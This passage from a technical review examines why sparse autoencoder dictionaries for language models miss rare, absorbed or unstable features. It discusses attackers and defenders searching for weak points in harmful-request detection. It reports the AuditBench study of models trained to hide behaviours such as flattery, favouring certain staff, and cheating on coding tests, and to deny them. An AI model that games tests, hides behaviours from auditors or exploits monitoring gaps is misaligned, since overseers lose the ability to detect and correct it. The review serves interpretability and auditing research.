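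Every feature in this data is a direction by construction, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the remaining failures to how SAEs are designed and trained. That seems right for their data, and it weakens the argument that SAEs fail on language models only because some concepts there aren't directions. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly those features correlate, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate what share of a real model's features a dictionary contains.

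SAEs can fail to recover nested concepts even in simple data. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial features, some of which occurred only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none of the 200 recovered the full dictionary. The typical latent had a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true feature, and about ten times too many latents were active.

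### Slow learning, and how much of it is fixable

An SAE may have room for a rare feature and still not learn it. Training improves each latent's direction in small steps, and their average size depends on how often the feature is active. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified setting where the SAE's estimates of which features are active stay fixed. If the most common feature is N times as frequent as the rarest, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least N times as long to learn as the fastest under plain gradient descent. For the two features above, N is 100,000. Most SAEs train with Adam, which rescales the updates and reduces the minimum ratio to the square root of N, or about 316.

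The rare feature also appears in very few training examples. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs for real models on 500 million tokens. In that much text, a feature active on 1 token in 10 million appears about 50 times, while one active on 1 in 100 appears 5 million times.

Vafaii and colleagues designed a method called BeFOND that rescales the updates to compensate for rarity. It also works out which latents are active through repeated steps, so that latents can compete to explain the same evidence. They tested it on data from SynthSAEBench, this time with 16,384 latents for the 16,384 features. They also tried altered training recipes for the standard designs, which mainly aimed to stop latents from falling permanently silent:

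| Design | F1 on the rarest quarter of features | Latents that never fired, out of 16,384 | F1 with the altered recipe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JumpReLU | 0.19 | 8,092 | 0.73 |
| BatchTopK | 0.30 | 1,672 | 0.59 |
| Matryoshka | 0.41 | 5,159 | 0.85 |
| BeFOND | 0.95 | 0 or 1 | not applicable |

Half of the entries in the JumpReLU dictionary did nothing, even though there were rare features left to learn. The altered training recipes fixed much of the problem, so a good part of the failure on this data comes from training methods that people can improve.

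However, the rare features in this benchmark are not very rare. The benchmark sets the lowest frequency at about 1 in 2,000, which is 5,000 times that of the rare feature in the example above. BeFOND also takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, with 524,000 latents, its best single latent identified a concept correctly 78.9% of the time on average across 113 tasks, compared with 77.4% for the best standard SAE trained on the same amount of data. Those tasks weren't chosen for rarity, so the comparison doesn't show how many of Gemma's rare features either dictionary has.

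The methods also depend on assumptions that nobody can check on a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a synthetic experiment with Group Bias Adaptation, a training method that aims to cover a chosen range of firing frequencies. The method recovered all 128 known features when the range was right and 3.9% of them when it was wrong. The ranking of designs also changes between tests. Matching pursuit, which picks latents one after another, recovered features poorly in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments with 4,096 latents. With 16,384 latents, it scored 0.82 on the rarest quarter, better than any of the standard designs in the table with their original recipes.

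### Which concepts had a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet gives the best-known coverage figures for a full-size commercial model. The researchers trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. To check whether a dictionary covered a concept, they gave the model a short prompt naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote descriptions of those latents, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept.

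Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The dictionary clearly left out some of what the model had learned about London.

The researchers then looked at chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones often didn't, though larger dictionaries covered more of the rare ones. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of working latents. Only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary worked, so a concept had an even chance of having a latent there if it appeared roughly once in 12 million tokens.

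If that pattern continued, an SAE would need about a billion working latents to have one dedicated to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The training data would have to grow too. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature, the amount of text it needs is proportional to the number of features it is meant to learn.

The halfway point is approximate because the researchers estimated frequency by searching for each name in text similar to the SAE's training data, and a search for the element lead also finds the verb. A concept without its own latent can also be represented by a combination of latents. For example, one latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City, but someone who searched the dictionary's labels for New York City would not find it.

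The study also couldn't separate the effect of the SAEs' training data from that of Claude 3 Sonnet's. The two datasets were similar, so a concept that was rare in one was also rare in the other.

### Changing what the SAE trains on

The dictionaries trained on clinical text left less error on such text than general ones did, so the SAE's own training data matters. It affects how much a latent for a rare concept reduces the training loss. If a concept appears on 1 token in 10 million in general text but on 1 in 10,000 in a specialised collection, a latent for it reduces the average loss 1,000 times as much when the SAE trains on the specialised collection.

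The same reasoning applies to web pages and conversations. Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with relatively few exchanges in which an assistant refuses a user's request. Many weak points would show up in such exchanges. For a similar reason, Google DeepMind's researchers tried adapting dictionaries to chat data when they wanted to detect harmful requests.

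In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) developed a general method for training specialised SAEs. They start with a small sample of text about a subject, search a large general collection for similar passages, and continue training an existing SAE on what they find. For physics, they used a sample of 9,200 tokens to find 13.9 million tokens of related web text. They used this text to adapt a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma-2b.

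The coverage measure counted a token as represented if it was among the ten tokens that some latent promoted most strongly in the model's output. The specialised SAE represented many more of the rare tokens in physics papers, often physics terms, than an SAE that had continued training on general web text. Its reconstructions also did less damage to the model's predictions on physics text. Since both SAEs described the same model, the difference must come from their training data. The same approach worked on toxic text.

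Using keyword search to find the extra text produced an SAE that did well on physics papers but much worse on physics questions written as instructions. Searching by meaning produced an SAE whose performance carried over better to these questions. Training repeatedly on the original sample also worsened results on the questions, probably because the SAE adapted to the sample's format.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss itself. An ordinary SAE minimises the average loss over examples. They replaced the average with a tilted loss:

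$$L_t = \frac{1}{t}\ln\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples, and a larger $t$ puts more weight on the worst ones. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10. Halving the large loss lowers the ordinary average only from 1.09 to 1.04, but it lowers the tilted loss with $t = 1$ from 5.4 to 1.4. In a small test on a model trained on children's stories, tilting reduced the worst errors on rare tokens and slightly raised the average error. It also tended to produce broader latents, which are better for noticing that something unusual is present than for controlling one narrow concept.

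Muhamed and colleagues' main practical test used a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so it had learned to rely on gender. They switched off latents connected with gender and measured accuracy on the group with the worst results, such as male nurses. Accuracy for that group rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with a general SAE and to 88.5% with a specialised one. When they also retrained the classifier, the two SAEs gave almost the same accuracy, at 89.0% and 89.5%.

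This test is weaker evidence about rare concepts than it appears, because gender is not rare and the researchers used labelled examples to choose which latents to switch off. The physics results are more relevant to coverage, though the method still needs examples of the subject to start from.

### Weak points in ordinary text

Nobody has measured how often weak points come up in ordinary text, but there is reason to expect many of them to be rare. Developers test and train their models on the kinds of request that users often make, so the weak points that remain are more likely to involve unusual inputs. Text collected from the web may contain few or no inputs like these. A dictionary trained on that text would be least complete for the concepts an attacker most wants to find.

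Some weak points may depend on an unusual combination of common features. If two independent features are each active on 1 token in 1,000, they are active together on 1 token in a million. A large dictionary would probably have a latent for each feature but wouldn't show that the combination matters. A dictionary of 16 million latents contains about 128 trillion pairs, far too many to check one by one.

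Researchers can test whether dictionaries expose hidden behaviours by training a model to have one. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to admit to it. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in a particular context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

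An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the hidden behaviour each time. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was correct in 35.5% of runs. Giving the agent a report of which SAE latents fired on 50 general prompts helped little with any type of model. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, raised success to 58.0% without using activations.

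The SAE did help with one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, because latents about AI governance and criticism of government helped it choose what to ask. Three other tools did better on the same model, with 14 or 15 successes. For the model that favoured Anthropic's staff, neither the SAE nor any other tool that used the model's internals helped.

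Missing latents are only one possible reason for these results. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had released the dictionary for the original Llama model, so its training could not have included the planted behaviours. The 50 prompts were also general. A latent for Anthropic employees is unlikely to fire if no prompt mentions them, so a behaviour with a rare trigger can stay hidden even if the dictionary has the right latent. The agent also sometimes had evidence that it didn't use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE report for that model included references to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

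Another way to use a dictionary is to look for latents that fire more strongly in an altered model than in the original. This requires a copy of the original, which someone studying a single stolen model may not have. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) includes this comparison for versions of Gemma 3 1B with planted behaviours, using Gemma Scope 2. It argues that how easily researchers can interpret a planted behaviour depends strongly on how it was trained in. Sheshadri and colleagues found something similar, with the agent succeeding in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged over all the tools. They also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves, because narrow training changes only a small, readable part of what a model represents.

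## Features that split, and entries that fail to fire

A dictionary can have a latent for a concept and still mislead people about where that concept occurs. The SAE may split the concept among several latents, or the latent may not activate on some of the inputs it seems to cover. Training the SAE to use few active latents makes the dictionary readable but contributes to both problems.

### Splitting

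Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied both problems using the first letters of words. First letters make a good test because the right answer is always known, though they have nothing to do with safety. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few words paired with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the activation on the new word. They trained a linear probe to detect each letter and looked for latents that did the same in Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

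In one dictionary, two latents matched the probe for the letter L, one firing on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and the other on tokens that start with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents together represent one broad feature. Chanin and colleagues detected it with sparse probes, adding one latent at a time and counting a split whenever the new latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. Adding a second latent raised F1 a lot for L but hardly at all for N.

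Splitting is mostly a nuisance. Both L latents are easy to find, and combining them catches every word starting with L. The finer distinction is sometimes useful. But someone who finds only one latent will underestimate how often the concept occurs, and switching that one off won't disable the other.

The broad concept may also end up with no entry of its own. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an SAE with separate latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation. If the model uses the general category, the dictionary shows it only indirectly, as something the three directions have in common.

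### Why a general latent goes silent

Split latents still cover the whole concept between them. Feature absorption leaves a gap, because a general latent doesn't activate on cases where a more specific latent activates instead.

Because "short" starts with S, an SAE with one latent for "starts with S" and another for "short" would normally need both to be active on that word. It can use one fewer by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and keeping the general latent off. The reconstruction is just as good, but the general latent now represents words that start with S, except "short".

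Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features. Each was a direction in a space of 50 dimensions, at right angles to the others, and always had strength 1 when active. The first feature was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered them perfectly. The researchers then allowed the second feature to be active only when the first was, as "short" implies "starts with S", and kept its overall frequency at 5%. The new SAE learned this:

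| Input | Share of inputs | Ideal latents | Latents the SAE learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General feature only | 20% | general on, specific off | general on, specific off |
| General and specific features | 5% | both on | general off, specific on |

The two independent features were unaffected.

Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. Let $f_0$ be the general direction, $f_1$ the specific one, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The two latents and the reconstruction are

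$$z_0 = \text{ReLU}\left((f_0 - \delta f_1)\cdot x\right), \qquad z_1 = \text{ReLU}(f_1 \cdot x)$$

$$\hat{x} = z_0 f_0 + z_1 (f_1 + \delta f_0)$$

If only the general feature is present, then $x = f_0$, $z_0 = 1$ and $z_1 = 0$, so the reconstruction is exact. If both are present, then $x = f_0 + f_1$, $z_0 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_1 = 1$. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta) f_0 + f_1 + \delta f_0 = f_0 + f_1$$

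which is again exact, whatever the value of $\delta$. Reconstruction error therefore gives the SAE no reason to avoid absorption. But the total strength of the latents, which an L1 SAE penalises, averages

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (2 - \delta) = 0.30 - 0.05\,\delta$$

Complete absorption lowers it from 0.30 to 0.25, so training favours absorption.

This version of the proof lets the specific latent's direction grow longer as it absorbs the general one, but many SAEs fix the length of every direction. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the argument still holds with fixed lengths. The specific latent then needs a strength of about 1.41 to rebuild both features, compared with a total of 2 for separate latents, and the average in the toy model falls to 0.27 instead of 0.25. The paper also shows that TopK SAEs have the same incentive, because absorption frees one of the k places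 for active latents, which the SAE can use to reconstruct something else.

The general latent doesn't always switch off completely. When Chanin and colleagues let the general feature vary in strength, its latent fired at 1.00 when the feature was alone and at 0.22 when both features had strength 1. At a general strength of 0.75, with the specific feature still present, it went silent. The absorbing latent adds the two directions in a fixed ratio, so the SAE uses a little of the general latent to correct the mixture. They call this partial absorption. It also appeared when the specific feature was active without the general one 5% of the time, with the general latent firing at 0.67 when both were present, so the specific feature doesn't always have to imply the general one.

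Strong pressure for sparsity can also remove the specific entries and leave the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, compare giving each member of a family, such as apple, banana and pear, its own latent with using one shared latent for fruit. Suppose $k$ members are active at once, each adding something of size $\alpha$ to what they share, and every active latent costs $\lambda$. The shared latent is cheaper when

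$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

One interpretation is that sharing avoids $k-1$ penalties but leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$. The formula predicted the switch point to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings that Zhang and colleagues tested.

### The word "short" in a real dictionary

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a prompt with several such words, it fired on all of them except "short". The probe classified "short" as an S word, and the model could spell it. Latent 1085 fired instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

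Latent 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on other S words, so the two latents added about the same amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

To test whether the model used that contribution, the researchers ablated latents, setting each one to zero and measuring how the output changed. Their measure was the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 had a far larger effect than removing any other latent. After they took the "starts with S" component out of the latent's direction, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. So the model got the first letter of "short" from a latent that a reader would probably label only as the word "short".

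### Measuring absorption

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues first collected the latents that together represented a letter, including any split ones. They then found words on which all of those latents were silent even though the probe identified the letter correctly. For each word, they estimated the effect of removing every latent that was active. They counted an absorption if the latent with the largest effect met two conditions:

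- Its direction had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.
- Its effect was at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The absorption rate is

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of true positives for the probe}}$$

The cosine requirement is weak, because about one in nine random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space would pass it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the ablation.

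Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. No dictionary matched the linear probes. Latents in sparser dictionaries, which have a low L0, tended to have few false alarms but many misses, while those in dictionaries with a high L0 tended to have the reverse.

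The metric probably undercounts absorption. It misses partial absorption because it only counts cases where the main latents don't activate at all. It also misses cases where several latents together replace the main ones, because it requires one latent to have a much larger effect than the rest. It doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to a later token, and changing the original word's activation has little effect.

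*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes partial cases by measuring how much other latents contribute along the probe's direction when the main latents supply less than the full amount. The paper also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

None of these studies measured absorption for harmful requests. But the condition that causes it seems easy to meet with such requests, since a request for help with a particular crime is also a harmful request. A dictionary with a latent for that crime could use one fewer active latent by leaving the general latent for harmful requests off.

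### Testing latents on similar text

An absorption test needs a concept with known answers, but *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) introduces a test that works for any kind of latent. It defines a latent's sensitivity as the probability that the latent fires on text similar to text known to activate it.

For each latent, GPT-4.1-mini was given 15 short passages that activated the latent and asked to write ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity was the fraction of the new passages on which it fired. The prompt contained no description of the latent, so a wrong description could not cause a low score.

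The main test used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents. They kept the 2,061 that fired on at least 15 passages in 2 million tokens and still fired on at least 90% of those passages after shortening them.

Most of the 2,061 latents had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. Someone who looked only at passages that activated one of those 23 would see a clear concept, but not that the latent misses most other examples of it. Interpretability scores correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24), so they are a poor way to identify these latents.

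Poor imitations by GPT-4.1-mini could have produced the same result, so the researchers had people, including at least one author, judge 102 passages without knowing where each came from. The judges rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated one. Only one of the 62 missed passages seemed unrelated, so the latents were failing to fire on text that people considered a match.

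Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. At 0.85, a latent misses about one matching passage in seven on average. Tian and colleagues saw the same decline across seven smaller families of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs.

These averages are weak evidence about rare concepts, because the selection rules removed 79% of the latents from the million-wide dictionaries. The removed latents were rare, or depended on more context than the short passages provided.

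### Rewording a sentence

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and tested whether less common latents that were active on a sentence stayed active when it was paraphrased. Their "rare" latents were active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, which is far more often than concepts with no dictionary entry occur.

Huang and colleagues varied the width and the number of active latents separately. A rare latent survived a paraphrase 64.5% of the time with 32 latents active, and 49.7% with 128. Quadrupling the width made almost no difference, so they attribute the decline to the number of active latents.

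This doesn't fit easily with the results of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with width and rose with the number of active latents, but the two studies measured different things. Tian and colleagues mostly used JumpReLU SAEs, common latents and newly written text, while Huang and colleagues used TopK SAEs and averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence before checking the latents. SAEs normally read one token at a time, so Huang and colleagues' percentages may not carry over to ordinary use.

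The explanation for the lost latents seems more general. In a TopK SAE, a latent just above the cutoff can drop out after a small change. One latent ranked 128th, the last place available, and fell to 155th after a paraphrase that preserved the meaning. In the group closest to the cutoff, 94.1% of latents dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Someone who records only whether a latent fired can't tell how close it was to the cutoff, but could from the encoder's scores.

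Adding a word can also switch off latents. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". If latents worked like a list of properties, the second sentence would keep the shovel latents and add some for yellow. They built 200 such sequences, with up to five adjectives before each noun, and looked only at the latents active on the noun.

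Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents stopped firing. This share grew with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the model. The main results come from the smallest Gemma 3 model, but models of up to 27 billion parameters showed broadly the same trends.

Some of this loss may be harmless. A latent might track something like a noun directly after "a", and an adjective between the two words breaks that pattern. Bolik and colleagues also checked whether the lost latents had been active at earlier layers. In the middle layers, about 60% had been, usually on the noun itself. The model may already have used that information, and an SAE that reads a single layer would miss it. About 80% of these previously active latents were close to zero on the noun when they disappeared, and few were strongly suppressed.

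Absorption could explain some of the losses, because "yellow shovel" is more specific than "shovel". But Matryoshka SAEs, which largely prevent absorption, showed similar losses, so there is probably another cause.

### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

The loss of a Matryoshka SAE adds up the errors of its nested dictionaries. Apart from a term that keeps latents from going permanently silent, it is

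$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

The toy model with four features shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the general latent but not the specific one. When both features are present, the squared error is 1 if the general latent fires and 2 if absorption silences it. Both features are present on 5% of inputs, so absorption adds 0.05 to the smallest dictionary's average error. It lowers the sparsity penalty by at most $0.05\lambda$, which is far smaller than the added error because Chanin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.00003.

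Bussmann and colleagues saw the effect in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the female-words latent no longer fired on "Lily" because that name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general latent for female names had no such gaps.

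They then compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B that had 65,536 latents, with 40 active on an average token:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The drop in absorption is large relative to the loss of two percentage points in explained variance, so someone who wants to find general concepts should probably accept the trade-off. Bussmann and colleagues think the result suggests that other problems with SAEs may also have simple solutions.

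The nested losses protect a latent only from later latents, so two that enter at the same size can still absorb each other. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, note that latents within a Matryoshka SAE can remain redundant or mix several concepts. They retrained one seven times, each time keeping the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions. They ended up with a reusable core of 197 latents out of about 65,000, and new SAEs built around this core did better on several benchmarks.

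Jin and colleagues looked for a remedy that would not sacrifice reconstruction. They add a penalty for pairs of latents with similar directions, which they calculate over a whole batch of examples instead of one at a time. For latents $i$ and $j$, the penalty is proportional to

$$\rho_{ij}^2\left(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_j\|_2\right)$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine between their directions (or zero if the cosine is negative) and $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s strengths across the batch.

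Suppose a feature appears in 100 examples, with strength 1 in each. If two latents each fire on 50 of them, the sum in brackets is $\sqrt{50} + \sqrt{50}$, or about 14.1. If one latent fires on all 100, the sum is 10. An ordinary L1 penalty is 100 either way, so it doesn't favor keeping the feature in one latent.

In tests on Gemma-2-2B, the method had less absorption and splitting than any other design that fully preserved the model's predictions. Matryoshka SAEs had even less of both, but they made the predictions worse. The method's mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs Jin and colleagues checked. They also warn that the penalty may merge different features with similar directions.

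*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Each specific latent has a parent and can fire only if its parent does. On GPT-2 small, this did about as well as Matryoshka on absorption and splitting, with better reconstruction. The main drawback was that many latents never fired.

Forcing latents to fire together doesn't guarantee they are related. In one of these dictionaries, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat". A test based only on which latents fire together would classify the political latent as a more specific kind of time latent. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents to point towards the specific concept, but some pairs in their trees still don't meet this requirement.

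Huang and colleagues tried to fix the problem at the TopK cutoff. They added a loss term that pushes the latents active on a sentence above their closest competitors on a paraphrase. On held-out sentences, this raised the survival rate of rare latents in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. The rate rose by only 1.7 percentage points in a Qwen model and fell by 0.8 points in Gemma-2-9B.

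### Interpreting a silent latent

A silent latent doesn't show that the feature is absent, but it is some evidence. How much depends on the latent's sensitivity.

Suppose there is an even chance that an input contains a feature, and that the latent for it never fires by mistake. If the latent has a sensitivity of $s$ and stays silent, the probability that the feature is present is

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{0.5\,(1-s)}{0.5\,(1-s) + 0.5} = \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

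If a latent has a sensitivity of 0.86, around the average for the million-latent dictionaries, then when it doesn't fire, the probability that its concept is present drops from 50% to about 12%. If its sensitivity is 0.2, the probability drops only to 44%. The passages that activate the latent can look equally convincing in both cases, so users need to measure its sensitivity separately.

Even a good average can mislead, because absorption makes a latent miss the same words consistently. The "starts with S" latent can fire reliably on a large sample of words and still miss "short" every time, even when the test is repeated with different sentences about short things.

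A latent for harmful requests may fail to fire on a harmful request because a more specific latent fires instead. The model may still represent the request as harmful and refuse it, so an attacker who takes the missing activation as a sign of a weak point could be wrong. A defender who relies on the general latent as an alarm would miss the request. Because absorption requires a more specific latent, it would affect kinds of harmful request that are common enough to have their own entries, including ones the defender already knows about.

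## How the dictionary changes with size, sparsity and random seed

An SAE's dictionary depends on its random starting weights and on the width and L0 its trainer chooses. These affect both how complete the dictionary is and what its entries mean. A dictionary is therefore not simply a list of the model's own features, and an attacker and a defender who train dictionaries on the same model can end up with different ones.

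### Two dictionaries from the same data

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights.

Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers first had to match those in one dictionary with those in the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents one-to-one so that the average similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. They ran it separately on the encoder directions, which determine when a latent fires, and the decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

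Two dictionaries for Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 latents, shared 42% of them. Two for Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Many of the unshared latents were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

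The overlap depends a lot on the training setup. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs. Longer training increased the overlap, while more latents, or more active latents, reduced it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found close matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size trained with a sparsity penalty, but compared only decoder directions.

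Agreement between dictionaries is also weaker evidence if they started from the same weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope suite used the same random seed, so similarities between those dictionaries may partly come from that shared seed. *Aligned Training* (2026) makes a similar criticism of archetypal SAEs, a design that other researchers had proposed as more stable.

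### Missing features or different axes

A low overlap between two SAEs may mean that each learned a different selection of the model's features, so each dictionary lacks concepts that the other has. It may also mean that both dictionaries cover the same region of activation space using different axes.

To see how the second could happen, take three features at right angles to one another. Another dictionary could describe the same space with these axes:

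$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2)$$

They are also at right angles, and either set can describe every point in the space (ignoring the rule that an SAE's strengths can't be negative). But no axis in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any axis in the other, so a threshold of 0.7 would show no overlap.

Someone looking for weak points may be able to recover missing features by training another dictionary. If the axes differ instead, the information is already there, but it is spread over latents that each mix several concepts, and possibly none of their labels names the right concept.

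Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability separately for each latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent $i$ in one dictionary, they estimated the chance that it would reappear in another:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a match for latent } i}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. About half were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 8 to 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures look much better than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two studies used different models and parts of the network, and Gerasimov and colleagues required only decoder directions to match.

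Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. They chose that ratio because unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents tended to be about spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of those descriptions and in 11% of the descriptions of stable latents. Stable latents more often tracked phrases and grammatical roles.

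This is reassuring for someone who wants to know what a model does on ordinary text, but less so for someone looking for weak points, because a latent for a rare and dangerous kind of request would barely change these averages.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found evidence for the different-axes reading. The unstable latents' directions had an effective dimension of 59 to 65% of the activation space, compared with about 80% for stable ones. The main directions among one dictionary's unstable latents also closely approximated the region covered by another dictionary's. So the individual latents changed from run to run while together describing mostly the same region.

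To see whether this could happen with known features, Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every dictionary, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, even though the planes found by different runs matched far better than chance. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model, and some of those latents may well be features that other dictionaries lack.

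Longer training doesn't eliminate the unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The stable latents seem to reflect something GPT-2 learned, since most of them disappeared when the researchers trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

### What a wider dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues asked whether a larger dictionary contains new information or only describes the same information in more detail. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsened it mostly duplicated what was already there.

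Adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one tended to help if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one was below 0.7. By that test, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were new compared with the 768 in the smallest, and adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure" and had no close counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

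The other 879 mostly described information already in the smaller dictionary. Some were finer versions of a single latent, and others combined several. To study the combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. It rebuilt 49,152 directions from 2,304 components, using about four for each.

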